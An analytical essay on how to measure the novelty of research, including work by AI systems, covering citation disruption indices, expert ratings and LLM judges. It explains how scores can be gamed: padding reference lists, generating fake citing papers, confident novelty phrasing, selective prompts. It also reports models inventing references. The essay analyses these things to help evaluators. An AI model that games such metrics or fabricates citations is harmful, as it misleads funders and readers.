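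A simpler fix is to ignore weak citation links. *Convergent validity of several indicators measuring disruptiveness with milestone assignments* (Bornmann and Tekles, 2020) compared several versions of the measure with a list of milestone papers chosen by a physics journal's editors. The version that best matched the list counted a later paper in group B only if it cited at least five of the original paper's references.

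Huang and Xie instead calculate the index separately for each reference and take the average. They tested this on six lists of prize-winning and landmark papers. Given a listed paper and an ordinary one, the new index ranked the listed paper higher at least 94% of the time. The original index did so between 26% and 79% of the time, depending on the list, and was worse than chance on some lists.

High citation counts may explain much of that success. Suppose 1,000 later papers cite a reference, and a tenth of the papers that cite the focal paper (the one under assessment) also cite that reference. If the focal paper has 5,000 citations, its score against the reference is (4,500 − 500)/5,500, or 0.73. If it has 50, the score is (45 − 5)/1,045, or 0.04. Prize-winning papers usually have many citations, so a fairer test would compare them with equally cited papers that won no prize.

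The new index also creates a new way to cheat, which is to pad the reference list with papers that no one else cites. In the beehive example, the study scores 0.26 against the popular reference and 0.70 against the obscure one, for an average of 0.48. It would score 1 against a reference that no other paper cites, so adding eight of them would raise the average to 0.90. Huang and Xie also define a version that gives more weight to highly cited references. This would make padding less effective, but leaving out a popular reference would then change the score more.

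### Waiting for the citations

*Synergy, not size* (2025) cites research finding that disruption scores become more stable if the evaluator waits at least five years. For a paper published today, that means waiting until at least December 2031. By then, the developer of the system that wrote the paper will probably have replaced that system several times, so the score would come too late to help anyone choose between systems.

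*Citations Are Late* (Ustyuzhanin, Trofimova and Zuenko, 2026) studied the shift from recurrent neural networks to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The paper introducing the Transformer appeared in 2017, so the five-year index couldn't register it until 2022. Even then the index was a poor guide. BERT, an influential early Transformer model, scored −0.06, and the database had split the original Transformer paper's record, leaving it without a usable score.

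Ustyuzhanin and colleagues had a language model read abstracts and record whether each paper relied on recurrent networks. Their signal crossed its threshold in early 2016, about six years before the index could have registered the Transformer. It crossed because reliance on recurrent networks had become unusually high, just before that reliance collapsed. It's hard to see how anyone in 2016 could have told from the signal that a replacement was coming. The signal also describes a whole field, so it can't assess a single paper.

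### When machines write the citations

The index relies on citation habits staying roughly the same, but language models may change them. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, removed citations from 1,746 conference papers on language processing and had six models fill the gaps. The models chose older papers than the human authors had, with 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations. They were also less critical, with 11% to 17% of their citations contrasting the cited work with the authors' own, compared with 19% in the human text. If models routinely add a famous predecessor whenever they cite a new paper, they will increase B and make new work look less disruptive.

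Researchers who use language models seem to cite differently from models working alone. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) found that authors who adopted language models began citing newer and less-cited work, and more books. This could raise their disruption scores, because fewer later papers would cite the same references.

Yan and Ni (2026), in *AI-assisted writing and the reorganization of scientific knowledge*, measured disruption in about two million papers. From 2023 onwards, an author's papers tended to score higher for disruption when they contained more AI-like text. In 2021 the relationship was negative. Yan and Ni counted citations for only one to two years and don't claim that AI caused the change.

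Bad references might explain some of it. In the gap-filling experiment, a bibliographic database matched 87% of the human authors' references but only between 40% and 82% of the models'. Liu, Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to invented or garbled references. Later authors can't cite a paper that doesn't exist, so a list with many invented references has the same effect as a shorter list, which raises the index.

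An owner can also manufacture citations after publication. Suppose the owner generates 20 papers that cite the beehive study and none of its references, at a cost of two dollars each. F rises from 6 to 26, and the index rises from 0.15 to 23/40, or about 0.58. For the same $40, the owner could lower a rival's score from 0.15 to −17/40, or about −0.43, by generating 20 papers that cite the rival's study together with one of its references. Excluding the owner's papers would stop the simplest form of this, but not papers published under invented names. A safer rule would count only citations from journals and conferences that the evaluator has chosen in advance.

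### What the index can add years later

An evaluator who can wait for citations could use the index to check whether researchers adopted an AI system's work in place of what came before. In 2031, for example, a funder could compare the 166 FARS papers with human papers of the same age, field, citation count and reference-list length. Many of the papers may have no score, since the index is undefined when no later paper cites either the paper or its references. A paper that nobody cites also can't have displaced earlier work. In Huang and Xie's data, 39% of single-author papers had no recorded citations.

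For a single result, reading the citing papers would be more informative than counting them, because the count doesn't distinguish papers that use a proof's method from papers that use only its result. If number theorists in 2035 use the chain of √X lifts on new problems and cite the Riemann proof as its source, the chain has become a method in its own right. They might instead cite the proof only to say that the hypothesis is true, in which case they have adopted the result but not the method.

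## Asking experts and language models to rate novelty

A funder choosing between research systems can't wait five years for citations, so it may ask people how novel the output is. Experts can recognise kinds of novelty that can't be detected by counting references or words, and they can rate work as soon as there is something to read. But they often disagree, and their novelty ratings may reflect their opinion of the work as a whole. Many developers now use an LLM judge instead, a language model that rates or compares outputs, which costs far less than an expert but makes its own mistakes.

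### Rating ideas before and after the work

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) ran the best-known comparison of human and machine ideas, in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* They asked 49 natural language processing researchers to write one proposal each. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model now several generations old, wrote proposals on the same seven topics. A language model then rewrote all the proposals in one style, and 79 researchers rated them from 1 to 10 without knowing which were machine-written.

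The human ideas averaged 4.84 for novelty and the AI ideas 5.64. A third group, AI ideas that Si had picked by hand, averaged 5.81. The AI's lead is unlikely to be due to chance, but ratings within each group had a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. By a rough calculation, a randomly chosen rating of an AI idea would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of a human idea only about 62% of the time.

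The human participants didn't submit their best ideas. Most came up with one for the study, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of the ideas they had ever had. The system generated 4,000 ideas on each topic, but only about 200 were distinct. When Si and colleagues split the reviewers into two halves, the halves agreed 56% of the time about which ideas were among the best or worst overall, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

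In a follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same team had 43 researchers carry out ideas assigned at random, 24 from the AI and 19 from people. Each spent more than 100 hours and wrote a four-page paper, which experts reviewed without knowing the idea's source. Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty. The AI ideas lost their lead, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

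A drop in novelty ratings is odd, because running an experiment doesn't change what earlier papers contain. Perhaps the proposals sounded new because they were vague about the part that would have looked familiar, and the finished papers had to fill it in. In that case, the later rating is better. Or perhaps disappointing results lowered the reviewers' opinion of everything else, which would make the earlier rating better. An experimenter could find out which explanation is right by giving some reviewers the finished paper without its results.

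More recent evidence also goes against the AI's early lead in novelty. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reports on a study in which 900 AI agents in 35 laboratories produced rigorous research but still needed human guidance.

### Predicting what experts will say

In September 2025 the UK Metascience Unit, a government team that studies how science works, launched the Metascience Novelty Indicators Challenge to see whether software could predict experts' ratings of papers' novelty. More than 41,000 experts rated 37,480 recent papers from all disciplines, according to Anajama (2026), in *Science Policy Research Unit joint metascience project*. The organisers didn't decide in advance what counted as novel, so an expert could give a high rating to a new theory, a new dataset or a new combination of old ideas. Thirty teams then tried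 to predict the ratings without seeing them. Under the challenge's rules, the £300,000 prize went to the indicator that best matched the experts' ratings.

A team at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany won with LENS, short for "LLM-Evaluated Novelty and Significance". Demes (2026), in *Should OpenAlex publish a novelty score?*, describes how it works:

1. A language model reads the paper and a selection of the works it cites.
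2. From these it reconstructs what researchers knew when the paper came out, and which questions were open.
3. It works out what the paper adds, such as an original method, a surprising result or the solution to an unsolved problem.
4. It collects arguments for and against the paper's novelty and weighs them.
5. It gives a score from 0 to 100, an interval showing its confidence, and a written justification.

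*AI identifies scientific novelty* (2026) defines novelty as a contribution to scientific progress, not just dissimilarity. This keeps nonsense from scoring well, but it also makes the novelty score depend partly on importance.

Neither Anajama nor the Jülich announcement reports LENS's accuracy or how often two experts agreed about a paper. The rate of agreement limits how accurate LENS can be. If each expert rated one paper, the average paper had only about 1.1 ratings, so much of the benchmark would consist of single opinions.

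Suppose a rating is the sum of a shared opinion, which averaging very many experts' ratings would reveal, and a personal error. If two experts' ratings of the same papers correlate at 0.25, then even a program that predicted the shared opinion exactly would produce ratings that correlate with one expert's at only √0.25, or 0.5. That is still twice the correlation between the two experts. Ben Steyn, who co-leads the Metascience Unit, probably has something like this in mind when he tells Anajama that a computer can detect the consensus "more reliably than a given human can detect it".

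A program can therefore beat individual experts at this task by ignoring their quirks, without being any better at recognising novelty. It will also learn whatever biases they share. If none of the experts remembers the 1994 thesis on swarming, they may all rate the beehive study as highly novel. An indicator that found the thesis and gave the study a low score would then lose points in the competition, even though the low score was correct.

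According to Demes, LENS's developers have validated it only on journal articles. A funder that wanted to use it on papers by AI systems would need to validate it separately for them, because a fluent paper with a thorough introduction is weaker evidence of careful work when a machine can write one for a few dollars.

### Novelty scores that follow quality

Liu and Zhai found strong signs of a shared bias in reviews from the ICLR machine-learning conference. In 2022 and 2023, ICLR asked reviewers for separate scores for "technical novelty and significance" and "empirical novelty and significance". For each kind of score, Liu and Zhai took the 100 highest-rated and 100 lowest-rated papers on which reviewers agreed, and rated them with eight automated systems. For seven of the systems, the correlation with reviewers' scores stayed between -0.2 and 0.2. The eighth, RAG-Novelty, uses a language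 model to rate a paper after giving it a summary of related work found by a search. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.69 with reviewers' scores for technical novelty.

But ICLR had accepted 88 of the 100 papers with high technical novelty scores and rejected 99 of the 100 with low ones, so any system that could predict acceptance would also have appeared to recognise novelty. When Liu and Zhai looked only at accepted papers, the correlation was small enough that it could be due to chance. They then replaced each paper's summary of related work with the summary from another paper chosen at random. The correlation over all 200 papers was still 0.68, so the evidence about earlier work had made almost no difference to the ratings.

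The result for accepted papers is weaker than it looks because 88 of the 89 came from the high-novelty group. They differed so little in novelty that even a perfect measure might have done badly. The swap is better evidence, but it shows only that the model relied on the title and abstract. The model could still have been judging novelty from what it had learned about the field in training. The safest conclusion is that, among papers on which reviewers strongly agreed, the reviewers' scores are so close to the verdict on the whole paper that they can't be used to tell a system that measures novelty from one that measures quality.

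The same problem affects RINoBench, a benchmark that takes its correct answers from the 2022 and 2023 ICLR novelty scores. Leading models gave reasons that closely resembled the reviewers', but their verdicts often differed. *NoveltyScope* (2026) describes a system that retrieves related papers and divides the scoring among four roles. It made smaller errors than a single model on 50 RINoBench examples, but this may only show that it is better at predicting what reviewers like, and it may not be better at judging novelty.

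NovBench tests models' written evaluations of novelty instead of scores. It contains 1,684 papers from a language-processing conference, each paired with what a reviewer wrote about its novelty. According to Information Matters' *Can AI really understand scientific novelty?* (2026), models wrote clearly and identified the main contributions fairly well, but tended to assess only some of them when a paper had several. General-purpose models were too positive, and specialised ones could be too critical. An editor who reads only the evaluation could easily miss these faults because the writing is clear.

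### Changing the reference pool

Liu and Zhai propose tests that need no ratings at all. They change a paper's reference pool and check whether the score moves in the right direction. This works even if nobody knows the correct score. Their three axioms state which direction is right:

1. Redundancy: the score should fall as the pool covers more of the paper's content.
2. Relevance: the score should rise as the pool becomes less relevant to the paper.
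3. Temporality: the score should fall as the pool moves later in time, because newer work will have absorbed more of what the paper contributed.

If P is the paper, C the pool and s the score, the simplest redundancy test adds a copy of the paper to its own pool and requires that

s(P, C ∪ {P}) < s(P, C)

Another test paraphrases a quarter of the paper's claims and inserts each into a different paper in the pool. Liu and Zhai ran these tests on 100 papers from each of ten topics in AI research.

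Two of the measures use embeddings. Yin and colleagues measure the distance to the nearest earlier paper. Relative neighbor density, from Wang, Cui and Jiang's *Enabling AI Scientists to Recognize Innovation* (2025), compares how crowded an idea's surroundings are with how crowded its neighbours' are. NovaScore breaks a paper into claims and checks each one against the pool. The table shows how often each system's score moved in the right direction, with no change counted as a failure.

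| System | Copy added | Paraphrase added | Quarter of claims scattered | Pool from a distant field | Later papers instead of the newest earlier ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest paper | 100% | 99% | 66% | 100% | 42% |
| Relative neighbor density | 99% | 97% | 53% | 99% | 36% |
| NovaScore | 73% | 49% | 43% | 46% | 31% |
| The AI Scientist, version 1 (three topics) | 70% | 73% | 50% | 89% | 40% |
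| RAG-Novelty | 28% | 26% | 24% | 29% | 17% |
| ARC | 100% | 60% | 2% | 3% | 2% |

RAG-Novelty, which agreed best with the reviewers, usually failed to lower a paper's score when an exact copy was in the pool. The simple distance measure almost always lowered the score in that test, but it showed no correlation with the reviewers' scores. Choosing a novelty check by its agreement with reviewers would therefore have favoured one that usually missed exact copies.

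Known claims are harder to detect when they are scattered across papers, because no single paper in the pool closely resembles the new one. Liu and Zhai's test allows for the possibility that a combination of known claims is itself novel, since it requires only that a paper score lower when some of its claims are known than it would if none were.

A system called OpenNovelty did much better at detecting redundancy. Its written assessments cite earlier work, so Liu and Zhai checked whether it cited the right papers. On 100 papers from two topics, it identified every exact copy, at least 96% of the paraphrases and about 77% of the scattered claims. It raised no false alarms on 99 unaltered pools.

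In Si and colleagues' pairwise tournament, a model repeatedly picks the better of two ideas. A paper's rank fell when a copy of it entered the tournament, but it fell by about as much when an unrelated paper entered.

The distance measure had more difficulty with real disputes about novelty than with planted copies. Liu and Zhai collected 197 cases in which an ICLR reviewer said a particular earlier work made a paper less novel. Adding that work to the pool lowered the measure's score in only 25% of cases and left it unchanged in the rest. The measure depends only on the nearest paper, and the work the reviewer named was typically about the eighth nearest.

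No system reliably gave a paper a lower novelty score against later work than against the newest earlier work. This may be partly because the axiom doesn't always hold, since an idea that nobody takes up can look just as unusual ten years later. But Liu and Zhai found that the systems did no better than chance even on the 22% of papers whose later pool included work citing them.

Liu and Zhai accept that a system could satisfy all three axioms and still be a poor judge. For example, a distance measure could give nonsense a high score without violating any of the axioms.

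### The same ideas, asked about differently

Developers often write a prompt for an LLM judge without testing whether the wording matters. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) tested six judges, three from OpenAI and three from Anthropic. They took their labels from reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026. A model extracted passages that affirmed or disputed a paper's originality, and an annotator agreed with the model on 47 of the 50 passages they checked.

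The novel group consists of 154 accepted papers, all in the top tenth of their area by rating. Most of each paper's reviewers called it original, and none disputed this. For the 145 less novel papers, every criterion is reversed. Because the two groups also differ in rating, a judge could do well by recognising good papers rather than novel ones, the problem Liu and Zhai had identified. A third group contains 154 ideas generated by Claude Sonnet 4.5.

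In one experiment, a judge chose the more novel of two ideas. It judged each pair six times, three times with each idea first, and an even split counted as a tie. One prompt told the judge that reviewers at a top AI conference had found one idea novel and the other not, and asked which idea they had found novel. Another prompt didn't mention reviewers and asked which idea was novel. When one of the ideas was machine-generated, GPT-5.4's accuracy was 52.6 percentage points lower with the second prompt, and its verdict changed on 86 of the 154 pairs (55.8%).

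Some of those changes may have been from a choice to a tie, which Sternlicht and colleagues counted as a failure. Because ties count as failures, an accuracy below 50% isn't necessarily worse than guessing. A judge that picked at random all six times would tie on 31% of pairs and score 34%. But a judge that gives different verdicts on a pair under the two prompts can't be right both times, so the instability is real whatever the correct labels are.

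Mentioning reviewers may have led the models to look for the abstract a conference would praise. When one idea was machine-generated, all six judges did better with the prompt that mentioned reviewers than with the standard prompt. Writing style doesn't seem to explain this, because Sternlicht and colleagues saw shifts in the same direction, some of them larger, after rewriting all the ideas in a common format.

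The judges also assessed ideas one at a time. The table gives their F1 scores, averaged over the novel human ideas and the generated ones. F1 combines the share of a judge's positive verdicts that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds, and a perfect score is 100.

| Judge | Standard prompt | No warning about trivial novelty | No definition of novelty | Five related abstracts added | Less reasoning |
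|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.1 | 81.8 | 78.0 | 67.6 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.4 | 70.3 | 82.4 | 76.6 | 81.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.9 | 89.3 | 92.5 | 89.2 | 85.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 75.0 | 69.3 | 75.9 | 73.0 | 76.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64.5 | 70.8 | 59.6 | 69.7 | 67.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.5 | 77.5 | 64.6 | 72.5 | 76.6 |

Removing the warning about trivial novelty helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 12.7 points and hurt Claude Opus 4.5 by 8.2, which reversed their order. Developers therefore have to retest a good prompt when they change models. Claude Opus 4.6 did well with every version of the prompt, so a strong judge can be fairly steady on this task. But its accuracy in choosing between two human ideas differed by 21 points depending on whether the prompt mentioned reviewers.

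Showing a judge related work helped surprisingly little, given that novelty depends on what came before. Sternlicht and colleagues read ten cases in which retrieval had turned a right answer into a wrong one. In one case, the judge first rated an idea joining two concepts as novel, as reviewers had. After it was shown a separate paper on each concept, it rated the idea as not novel, calling it "a direct combination of existing ingredients". Under patent law, finding each concept in earlier work wouldn't by itself make the idea obvious. In another case, the judge first correctly called an idea a collection of known parts, then rated it as novel because none of the five retrieved papers contained all of it.

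Better search didn't solve this. A newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had no limit on searches or reasoning, but it scored 11 points below Claude Opus 4.6 and cost ten times as much as the judges with simple retrieval. Two purpose-built novelty checks, one from The AI Scientist, scored 8 to 29 points below the cheapest ordinary prompt.

Sternlicht and colleagues deliberately used a weak source for the generated ideas so that they could assume each one was less novel than the human idea paired with it. The source was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was more than a year old and was given only the name of a research area, with no search, tools or feedback. To check the assumption, a computer science professor compared 30 pairs, 25 of which Claude Opus 4.6 had got wrong, without knowing which ideas were human. The professor preferred the human idea every time and considered none of the generated ones novel.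 That supports the labels, although one person's judgment is limited evidence and the professor may have recognised machine-written text. The accuracy figures would be less reliable for ideas from a stronger system, and they don't measure how novel the best current systems' ideas are.

LLM judges may be especially lenient towards other models' work. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* reports that these judges consistently rated machine-written research questions as highly novel and calls the effect a "novelty mirage".

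### Raising the rating without changing the idea

The easiest way to game a rating is probably to claim novelty confidently. In *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, Kousha and Thelwall (2026) looked for 282 three-word phrases that claim novelty in the abstracts of 99,245 articles that British universities had submitted to a national research assessment. ChatGPT gave higher average scores to abstracts with these phrases in all four broad subject groups. In 30 of 34 narrower fields, the difference was larger for originality than for significance or rigour.

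Researchers whose work is original have more reason to call it original, so the phrases may not have caused the higher scores. But these abstracts also tended to rank better with ChatGPT than with a measure based on the human assessment, which suggests that the phrases had some effect. An evaluator could test this by asking ChatGPT to score the same abstracts again with the phrases added or deleted.

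A paper can also get a high novelty rating without evidence for its claims. In *Can AI tell if your research is actually new?*, Arleo describes testing a novelty tool on a fabricated paper with made-up units, misapplied physics equations and no data. The tool has a panel of 5 to 10 LLM judges rate a paper's originality, challenge to consensus, bridging of disciplines and coherence. An early version gave the paper 0.70, "Moderately Novel". Arleo then added a screen for evidence and falsifiability, and the score fell to 0.40.

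That is an improvement, but the tool caps literature reviews at 0.45, so an honest review can score only slightly higher than the fake. Arleo also built the screen after seeing this paper, so a fair test would use new fabrications by someone else. The tool also applied the cap to a genuine theoretical paper, which it classed as a synthesis, but gave the same author's empirical follow-up 0.72. Such a rule might well have capped Einstein's 1905 paper on relativity, which had no new data. Arleo has not yet compared the tool's scores with experts' ratings.

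A developer can unintentionally inflate a system's ratings by using the same judge to select ideas and then grade them. Suppose a judge's scores correlate at 0.3 with actual novelty, both follow bell curves, and the developer keeps the best-scoring of 100 ideas. That idea's score will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, but its actual novelty will be only about 0.3 × 2.5, or 0.75, standard deviations above the mean, and the rest of its score will be the judge's error. A second judge of the same quality with independent errors would on average score the idea only 0.3 × 0.75, or about 0.2, standard deviations above the mean. A judge built on a similar model would probably share some of the first judge's errors and give a score in between.

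Si and colleagues avoided this problem in their first study by having a model rank the AI's ideas but people rate them. Training a system on a judge's scores is riskier than using them to filter ideas, because the system can learn to write whatever the judge overrates.

Developers can also choose the prompt given to the judges. Sternlicht and colleagues had judges compare ideas from a stronger and a weaker model of the same family. Changing only the prompt moved the stronger model's share of wins by up to 29 percentage points. A developer who tried several reasonable prompts and reported only the one that most favored their model could make a modest lead look large.

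LENS reconstructs earlier knowledge from the works that a paper cites. A copied idea could therefore look new if the paper doesn't cite the closest source and the model doesn't recall it from training. This error would be less likely if LENS also ran its own search for earlier work.

OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research, was considering adding a novelty score based on LENS to the works it lists. Demes points out that publishing the full method would let people check the score but would also make it easier to tailor papers to it. RAND Europe's *Metascience Novelty Indicators Challenge* says that upcoming policy workshops will consider perverse incentives. The Metascience Unit hasn't committed to using such indicators, and Research Agenda's *The metascience unit sets out its thinking on AI-powered research evaluation* (2026) quotes Steyn's view that value judgments about research quality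 "ought to remain human-driven".

An evaluator who needs to use an LLM judge anyway can mix controls into every batch. They might hide 20 disguised old papers and 20 confident fabrications among 160 real outputs, fix the prompt beforehand, and not tell the developer which judge they will use. If 15 of the 20 old papers score as high as the system's best ideas, the evaluator should disregard the ratings for that batch, even if the average is high.
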